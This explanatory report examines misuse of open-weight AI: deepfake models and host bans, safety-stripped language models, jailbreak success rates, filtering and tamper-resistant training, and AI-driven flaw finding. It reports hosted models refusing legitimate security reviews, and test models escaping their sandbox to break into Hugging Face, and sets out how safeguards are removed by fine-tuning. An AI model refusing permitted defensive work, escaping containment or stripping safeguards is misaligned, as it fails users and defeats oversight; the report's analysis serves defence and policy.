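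These figures don't show how many sexual images people made, because each download could have produced none or thousands, and nobody can count what people generate on their own computers. Many of the models' tags or descriptions indicated sexual use, but for ethical reasons the researchers didn't generate any images themselves.

The hosts' rules had not prevented this. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it showed, but seemed to act mainly on complaints. It hosted nearly 200 of the deepfake derivatives in the smaller sample. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with a fully clothed portrait. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for photorealistic images of children, which the site banned and actively screened for. They took this to mean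 that a host can enforce a rule when it tries. Their absence from Civitai may also mean that such models circulate elsewhere. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material.

### What changed after the hosts acted

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. In April it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned all models of real people, also citing new American and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. An update to the Oxford study's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly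 downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), said that all 35,000 models in the study would be removed.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted anything, so users had time to prepare. They organized on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July. That is about 15% of the number the Oxford researchers had counted, although the most popular models were probably the most likely to be saved.

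Other copies went to CivArchive, a site with looser rules. *Monet* (2026), which tracks image models tailored for harmful services, found a large and sudden migration there right after Civitai's April changes. It counted 10,678 such models on Civitai and 8,318 on CivArchive. The number of new ones added to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But Civitai announced its ban on real people only in late May, so that comparison is weak evidence about the ban's effect.

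*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 98.7% of the sexual image models users shared there came through a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download. Deletion therefore often failed to make a model unavailable to people who knew where to look. The 63% is not the survival rate for all deleted models, since an archive of deleted models naturally contains many of them.

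The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies to published images regardless of which model made them, so it works partly as a target-side defense. It doesn't prohibit making an image and keeping it private, or sharing a model that can make one.

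MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down about a week after Congress passed the bill, though nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three other sites and found that activity moved to them, with no overall slowdown. In one year, each had more posts and contributors than MrDeepfakes had in seven years. One of them began to surge in March 2025, before the bill passed. The paper suggests that users expected the law, but the surge could also reflect growth already under way. The study came out in February 2026, so it can't show whether the 48-hour rule has helped.

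### Whether friction helps

Defenders of these measures reply that a restriction can work even if some people get around it, because most misusers take the easiest route and many will give up if that route is closed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that although developers create the models, distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how easy the models are to get.

Some of the evidence supports this. People on 4chan relied overwhelmingly on one convenient archive, although they had many other ways to exchange files. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported in July 2025 that Tensor.Art, another sharing site, had also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and that their makers were running out of easy places to host them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who explained that a respected maker of LoRAs shared them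 only by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users, because the maker was American. Torrents still work, but a casual visitor is less likely to come across one than a page on Civitai.

Supply was also concentrated. All the celebrity models in the Oxford count came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the busiest uploaders could slow the flow of new models, although making a replacement for any one model takes only 15 minutes.

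The strongest evidence on the other side is that the forums kept growing. *It Takes a Forum* also found a brief rise in the sharing of models and tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, which suggests that some users moved there. But people who post on such forums are the most committed users, so friction should affect them least. These studies don't capture a teenager who thinks of making a fake nude of a classmate, finds no simple way to do it and loses interest. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys from before the ban in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Repeating those surveys would test the effect of friction better than counting forum posts, though they would also pick up images from closed models and from apps that don't depend on Civitai.

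Payment pressure restricted lawful pornography along with abusive models, and the firms that applied it don't answer to any court or legislature for what they restrict. It may still be worth it for image abuse, because each person who gives up can mean one fewer victim. Making models harder to get offers much less protection against an attack that needs only one determined person, because that person will use the archive, the torrent or a private copy.

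## Stripped versions, and safeguards built to survive modification

Language models without safeguards are easy to get. According to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and many have "uncensored" in the name so that others can find them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608 repositories of such modified models. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because people repackage the same model in different compressed formats and each version can have its own repository. Sokhansanj also tested 20 representative models with unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. On average, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and modified models with 80.0%.

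Many people want stripped models for ordinary reasons. A crime novelist may be tired of refusals, and a security tester may need a model that will discuss attacks. A stripped model is also only as dangerous as its abilities allow, so the concern grows with the strength of the original. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a guarded model and its stripped version widens as models get larger. Removing safeguards therefore matters most for the strongest open models.

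### How well GLM's safeguards hold

Some open models have safeguards that users can bypass without modifying the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious users, but added that defenders can use it too.

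The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also assessed GLM-5.3, publishing its results twelve days before Anthropic. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI's report on the previous version, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), examines the safeguards closely, and its results are more mixed than Anthropic's.

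CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often reduced the useful detail in its answers. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but stated no malicious intent, and it refused none. The safeguard therefore depended largely on users stating a malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

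A second outside test, by the nonprofit SaferAI, fits this pattern. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A security team doing legitimate work would run into the same refusals. Anthropic's answer is to offer Mythos, a version of its Fable 5 model without the hacking safeguards, only to organizations it has vetted, as the journalists Baptista and Chen explain. A closed developer can therefore offer a stripped model and still choose who uses it.

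CAISI tested the American models in this comparison as the public gets them, with external filters running where the developer had set them up. Some of their resistance comes from these filters and would disappear if the developer published the weights. An open model's low refusal rate may reflect careless training, but the comparison doesn't show that a hosted model's training would do any better without the filters.

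All these results also come from models whose built-in safeguards are still in place. CAISI did not test stripped versions, and it calls its figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. If Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse every dangerous request in Anthropic's test, casual misuse would have been harder, but the change would not have affected anyone willing to download a stripped copy, for whom only the model's underlying abilities matter.

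### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a little further training can bring it out again. A developer can instead use data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the text the model first learns from, so that the model doesn't learn it. Filtering has to happen before training begins.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, to compare models that differed mainly in what the filter had removed. They targeted knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with multiple-choice questions about neighboring topics, which stand in for the dangerous information.

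The filter first used a list of technical terms to flag possibly relevant documents, then ran a small classifier on them to select which to remove. Because the classifier ran only on flagged documents, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents. Even so, the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they did little better than guessing on the biological questions.

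The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models were substantially resistant to this training, which ran for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the best of them by more than a factor of ten.

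Renting the hardware for that attack would cost tens of dollars. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so the attack took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A high-end processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second would finish in under nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats a cheap attack on a small model, which earlier safeguards could not do, but leaves open whether it would defeat one that cost a thousand times as much. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack, so an attacker could try much harder before it would be simpler to train a new model.

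Besides needing money, the attacker has to collect the right text and judge whether the retrained model's answers are correct. A team of trained biologists could do this, but not novices, whose abilities a knowledgeable model would raise the most.

### Putting the information in the prompt

However carefully developers filter training documents, a model can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they tested a filtered model. Reading comprehension is a general skill, so a language model that has never read about a subject can still summarize a paper on it, answer questions about the paper and apply its contents. Many operators also connect their models to search tools, which can fetch such papers automatically.

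A filtered model still gives some protection because it can work only with what a novice or a search tool finds. From an unfiltered model, the novice can also learn which step they have overlooked. The protection depends on how hard the right documents are to find, so filtering helps a good deal where the knowledge is scattered or unwritten, but little where one public document explains everything.

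O'Brien and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. Circuit breaking gave some protection against information supplied in the prompt, while filtering protected better against retraining. But none of the defenses they tested held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied information in the prompt.

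### Where filtering works

Biology may be close to the best case for filtering. Reviewing the research, Casper and colleagues find that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for niche scientific topics, and for simple tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. A model can learn to be rude from very little text, far less than it needs to learn virology.

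The details of the filter matter too. OpenAI researchers found one such filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues. That result is hard to compare with the success of *Deep Ignorance* because developers seldom disclose how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to find it. Scale may also explain part of the difference, since larger models learn more from each document and can infer facts that no single document states. It is unclear whether they need much more aggressive filtering, or whether a dangerous ability could emerge from text that every filter would pass.

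A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. A filter built around English terms, for example, may miss the same material in Russian or Chinese. Fixing the problem could then mean starting again, which a company racing to release its next model will be reluctant to do.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, tried filtering on a much stronger model and for a different danger. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which is still well above the 33% its predecessor scored.

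Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of one generation's progress. K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than its predecessor with the filtering, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without it. An attacker who switched from the previous Kimi to the filtered one would still gain far more than the filtering had removed.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it relies so heavily on ordinary programming. Finding a flaw requires understanding what a program does and noticing where it could go wrong, and a model learns this from the same code and bug reports that make it a good programmer. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and they give offensive and defensive security as their example. A filter strict enough to make K3.1 Pro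 a poor hacker might also have made it a poor programmer, which few customers would want. It would certainly have made the model less useful to the security teams that advocates of open models hope to equip.

Moonshot's figures also don't show how long the reduction would last. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model can't easily relearn a field of biology from a modest amount of text. But K3.1 Pro already has most of the skills hacking requires, so someone restoring the rest would have less to teach it.

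### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer who cannot leave an ability out of a model may try to make the safeguards on it hard to remove. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights until the model behaves well, while tamper-resistant training adjusts them until it would also keep behaving well after someone tried to retrain it.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) describe one version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, attacks the copy with harmful fine-tuning, and measures how dangerous it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less, while also practicing ordinary tasks so that the model remains useful. If θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after attack A, the aim is to minimize

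L(θ) + λ × average of H(A(θ)) over the practice attacks,

where L is the model's error on ordinary tasks, H measures its dangerous ability, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards built this way survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, compared with the few dozen that earlier ones had lasted.

The formula also shows the method's weakness, which is that it lowers the *average* danger over the attacks the developer thought to practice. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can look for it after the weights are public, when the developer can no longer respond. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the published tests of two such methods and found that small changes to the attack setup could be enough to defeat a safeguard that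 had seemed durable.

A related approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to forget a dangerous subject, but it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite research that broke leading unlearning methods with a trivial amount of further training on unrelated material. Because that material contained nothing about the subject, the recovered knowledge must still have been in the model.

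No current method has withstood every attack researchers have tried on it. Tse and colleagues report that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when testers try the full range of changes that someone with the weights can make. Honest users routinely make some of these changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another. Casper and colleagues think complete resistance is unachievable because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make removing safeguards so burdensome that fewer people do it.

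Tamper resistance deters fewer attackers than it might, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and share the stripped model. It does more to prevent accidents. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes could unintentionally weaken the model's safety training, and this would be less likely with a tamper-resistant model.

Other proposals would change what the developer publishes. One is to train a model so that certain abilities sit in a separate module, which the developer removes before release. The removal would be as durable as filtering, and vetted users could still get a version with the abilities, but researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. Another is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware that checks for permission. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models, and it would give up much of the appeal of open weights,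 because whoever grants permission could also refuse it.

### The burden moves to training and to everyone else

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and Z.AI, is the fullest attempt to turn these findings into rules for developers. It adapts an earlier framework for advanced models in general, under which developers manage moderate risks by verifying who their customers are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it. None of these measures works once the weights are public.

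Tse and colleagues therefore shift some of the work to the period before and during training, where they consider data filtering one of the most durable defenses available. They shift the rest to hosting sites, companies that adapt models, and society at large. They also want open models to meet a stricter test of capability, because a level of skill that is tolerable behind a monitored service may not be tolerable in a file that anyone can alter. Testers should judge a model by what a well-funded team could get out of it after modification, not by how it behaves on release day.

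The result of that judgment places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgment | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from stripped versions | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards in place | Gradual or restricted access, such as for vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspended or postponed |

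The green zone sets a demanding standard because stripped versions of a model count. Refusal training can't move a model into the zone, since stripping removes it, so only weaker abilities or a better-protected society can. By that reasoning, how well GLM-5.3 could hack matters more than the 64 to 100% in Anthropic's tests to whether it belonged in the green zone.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because outside security partners examined it before the weights were published. That review gave time to prepare. But a gradual release limits who has the model only until its last stage, after which a yellow-zone model is as available as a green-zone one. A developer who intends from the start to publish the weights has to be confident that the risk will have fallen far enough by then, or not publish them.

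The framework has less to offer when a model is found to belong in the red zone only after it has been published. Nobody can reverse the release, so Tse and colleagues say the response must shift to the wider ecosystem. They suggest marking weights so that investigators can trace a derivative to its source, watching the derivatives on public sites, and having those sites check who downloads what. They acknowledge that determined people can defeat the markings and that sites do not reliably carry a model's use restrictions over to its derivatives. The framework is also voluntary, and Z.AI helped write the rules it would have to follow, so the framework's value depends on whether a developer ever holds back a model because of it.

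### Money and skill

Defenders of open release reply that the strongest open models are enormous, so a person who downloads a stripped copy still needs the hardware to run it.

The barrier is lower than the size of the models suggests, because the machines can be rented. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 700 gigabytes of memory. It fits on a server with eight high-end processors that have 141 gigabytes each. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 for a week of continuous use. That would deter a bored teenager but not a ransomware gang that expects to collect millions. The cloud company has account and payment records it can examine, but it doesn't normally read what customers type into their own copy of a model.

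Capable models are also getting cheaper for attackers to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivaled two of the leading American models on autonomous tasks at roughly half the running cost, and that security researchers saw the barrier to entry falling. Smaller models are even easier to run. More than half of the stripped models that Sokhansanj identified came in a file format designed for consumer hardware, and some with 14 billion parameters complied with unsafe requests as readily as others five times their size. These models are much weaker than GLM-5.3, so for now an attacker has to choose between a strong model and one that is easy to run.

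Skill is a less reliable barrier than money. Someone else has usually stripped the model already, and a model that can build an exploit by itself supplies much of the expertise its user lacks. The user still has to choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into profit. Those tasks have kept many would-be criminals from succeeding, though models can help with some of them too.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But serious intrusions often go unnoticed for more than a month, and the developer has no record that would connect a private copy to an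 attack.

It is harder to say how long the cost of running a model will keep protecting anyone. A commentary in Lawfare predicts that everyone will eventually be able to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a computer on their desk. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems. The small effect of Moonshot's filtering supports that advice for hacking. But the commentary is too pessimistic about biology, where developers can still leave out much of the dangerous knowledge and the systems that need protecting include human bodies.

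## AI as a tool for finding and fixing security flaws

Software repair is the advocates' best case for open models, because once a flaw is fixed, no model can exploit it, including copies whose safeguards have been removed. But the case requires separate evidence that AI gets flaws fixed and that defenders need open weights to fix them.

### From a crash to an accepted fix

Fuzzing, the usual automated way to search for flaws, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records any that make it crash. A language model can also read the code, guess where the programmer made a mistake and write an input that triggers it. Someone then has to confirm that a crash comes from a real flaw in the current version and judge what an attacker could do with it. Next, someone has to write a fix and check that it removes the flaw without breaking the program. The project's maintainers then have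 to accept the fix and publish it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured how much of this work AI could do unaided in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers copied real open-source programs and planted flaws in them, most modeled on past flaws. Seven finalist teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Teams earned up to six points for a working fix and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw, but slow answers lost up to half their points.

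The AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and fixed 25%. Teams in the final submitted their fixes in an average of 45 minutes.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but it counted any scoring success as a task, such as a crashing input or a correct verdict on a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. This figure is somewhat high because seven teams paid separately to search the same code.

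Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with attacks written by a language model, and each method helped the other. Even a model's failed attempt could give the fuzzer a better starting point. The security company Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Its engineers believed that a mid-tier model would be good enough if they broke the problem into small enough steps.

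The contest was easier than real work in some respects. The organizers supplied the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test, and they didn't score the five challenges that lacked them. They tested fixes strictly, running each one against every crashing input that any team had found, which exposes a fix that blocks one route to a flaw and leaves another open. But they penalized wrong submissions lightly. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its score, whereas in a real project a maintainer would have had to read every wrong submission.

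The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs, and the teams supplied 11 fixes, all for the Java ones. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that outside engineers followed up a longer list of 27 candidates and reproduced every one, but some did not need a security fix. A few projects had already changed the code. Systems also need to account for which failures a program's maintainers consider security flaws. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any kind of error when processing a document, so they don't treat such errors as security flaws.

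### What maintainers have fixed so far

Far larger searches followed. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, withheld it from general sale, and launched Project Glasswing to use it for defense (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes the results on a dashboard.

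According to Anthropic (2026), a year of these searches had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. The outside firms had checked 1,862 of these, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had fixed 629 flaws.

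Some of the flaws were serious. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. Another, which the dashboard lists as critical, was in OpenSSL, whose developers had been cleaning up their code since Heartbleed. But the 629 fixes amount to 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported and less than 2% of the candidates. The count covers open-source code that Anthropic searched, so it excludes flaws that Glasswing's members have found or fixed in their own products.

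The 12% figure is likely to rise, because many of the reports are recent and fixes take time. There are also backlogs at the earlier stages. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and it has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Roughly 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed by outside firms nor sent straight to a maintainer. At the past year's average pace, the firms would need more than four years to review them.

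OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, adds people to the later stages. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes security engineers who review findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes. Trail of Bits supplies many of the engineers. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). An undated running tally by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 reports in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of these, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision.

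A third of the reports had led to a written fix, and maintainers had already accepted 69% of those fixes. The true acceptance rate may be lower, since the tally has no separate category for fixes that maintainers rejected. Even so, maintainers usually seem willing to accept a fix that someone else has written and checked, but most reports still lack one.

Some teams from DARPA's contest have also used their systems to look for flaws in real software. Woeste reports that the FuzzingBrain team found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, found 25 flaws in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed.

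| Search | Flaws found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| FuzzingBrain, after the contest | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Team Atlanta, after the contest | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic's open-source searches | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the planted flaws had no maintainer to convince and the programs have run for different lengths of time. But the two programs that produced thousands of reports have the lowest shares, which is consistent with AI being able to generate reports faster than people can handle them.

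### Z.ai's ledger

All the large totals so far come from closed models. The main evidence for an open model is *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), a public list that Z.ai put online on August 14, 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3. It listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 107 rated critical and 990 rated high. Z.ai had published details of 53 of them. These include flaws in the Linux kernel, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system, which have official identification numbers that anyone can look up.

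The ledger's summary does not include the number of flaws that maintainers have confirmed or fixed. It is also unclear how much of the work the model did. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found the flaws. Blanco points out that outside groups had submitted most of the entries, including 1,364 from the company Clouditera Security and 537 from laboratories at two Chinese universities. To Blanco, these look like the numbers of a disclosure program rather than those of a model.

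Z.ai had good reason to keep the other 2,383 entries secret until fixes were ready, but outsiders can't yet check the ledger's more striking claims, including that the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. Until they can, the ledger is evidence that people working with open models can find serious flaws, but only weak evidence of how much software those models have helped to repair.

### The load on maintainers

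Early AI searches produced mostly noise. Blanco cites an experiment from the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test of hacking ability developed at the University of California, Berkeley. AI agents searched 60 projects for new flaws and produced 759 crashes. Only 35 still happened on the latest version of the software, and manual review reduced these to nine distinct new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

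Blanco advises security teams to plan their staffing around that ratio because people have to sort the crashes, but this probably overstates the human work. If someone spent half an hour on each of the 759 crashes, each confirmed flaw would take 42 hours. But a script can rerun the crashes on the latest version and discard those that no longer happen. That leaves only 35 to examine, which reduces the time to about two hours per flaw.

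The 94% that the outside firms confirmed for Anthropic suggests that false alarms are now a smaller problem for the best models. It is a different measure, since a model's written finding contains more analysis than a raw crash, and the firms may have started with the most promising candidates. However, accurate reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers, who have to fix the real flaws but can simply close false reports.

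Maintainers still receive plenty of false reports, because anyone can now use AI to search for flaws. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warns that people without expertise can easily find real flaws and can just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Maintainers have to tell the two apart, often in their spare time.

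The curl project, whose file-transfer tool is used in a vast range of devices, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, after its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained for months about worthless submissions written with AI. Rewards give skilled people a reason to look for flaws, but when a report takes minutes to generate, they also encourage everyone else to submit one in the hope of being paid.

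The flood of reports has also weakened the custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described the processes of several large projects as "bursting at the seams". Stanley coordinates flaw reports for those projects, which keep a report private for at most 90 days. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in private. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, supported this by noting that the company was seeing duplicate reports. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed others who seemed to be reaching the same view, including the developers of the Linux kernel and of several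 programs that look up internet addresses.

As with Heartbleed, such duplicates strengthen the case for reporting a flaw, since a criminal may well find it too. But they also make delaying the fix dangerous.

A case from October 2026 illustrates both points. The security company Calif, working within Patch the Planet, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. OpenAI reported that another security company, Wiz, had independently found the same flaw and a related one. PHP's maintainers led the repair while other companies, including Cloudflare, prepared protections for the day of the announcement. The work took two months, during which an attacker could have found the same flaws. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn on the experience to create a five-stage plan under which a project's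 maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

The queue also matters for Varian's condition for defenders, that a new tool must reduce their costs by at least as large a proportion as it reduces attackers' costs. An attacker has to find one flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, fix it, test the fix and get the maintainers to accept it. A model that helps only with the search therefore saves the attacker a larger share of the total cost. Models have to speed up the later stages as well if they are to favor defenders, so DARPA was right to give most of the points for fixes.

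### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best evidence for the advocates' second claim, that defenders need open weights, came from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was internally testing some models' hacking ability. Perrigo recounts that the models broke out of their sealed environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown exploit to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it first described the attack publicly. It found out five days later, when OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

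*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, published by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, describes Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion. The security team gave the logs to leading hosted models to help work out what the intruder had done, but the models' safeguards blocked the request because the logs were full of malicious commands and exploit code. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open-weight model.

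Accounts differ on what Hugging Face needed the open model for. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using one. OpenMined writes that the team had already detected and contained the attack and needed the model to investigate it. Axios also describes GLM-5.2 as a tool for the investigation. If OpenMined and Axios are right, the refusals delayed Hugging Face's understanding of the attack but not its containment.

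A model five months behind the strongest available was good enough for the team, as long as it didn't refuse the material. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026.

Within days of the news, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defense. Nvidia argued that defenders lose time when speed matters most if they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. Nvidia sells the chips for those machines. Its argument fits what happened to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face faced two separate problems. The hosted models refused a legitimate request, which their developers could have allowed without publishing any weights. Hugging Face also had no say in that decision, and only a model under its own control could change that.

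Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had a similar experience with less at stake. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI assistant that Ng helped create. Neither would complete the review. One stopped partway, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

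Open weights have a benefit here, because the hosted model had no way to determine whose code it was given. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have uploaded the same files and made the same request. Hugging Face's logs posed a similar problem, since an attacker might also want help with a file full of exploits. A developer that can't distinguish defenders from attackers has to refuse both or help both, and publishing the weights helps both.

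### Vetted access and who lacks it

Closed developers are trying to distinguish between customers by checking their identities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The models can then be more permissive for approved organizations. In June 2026, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). With such access in July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2.

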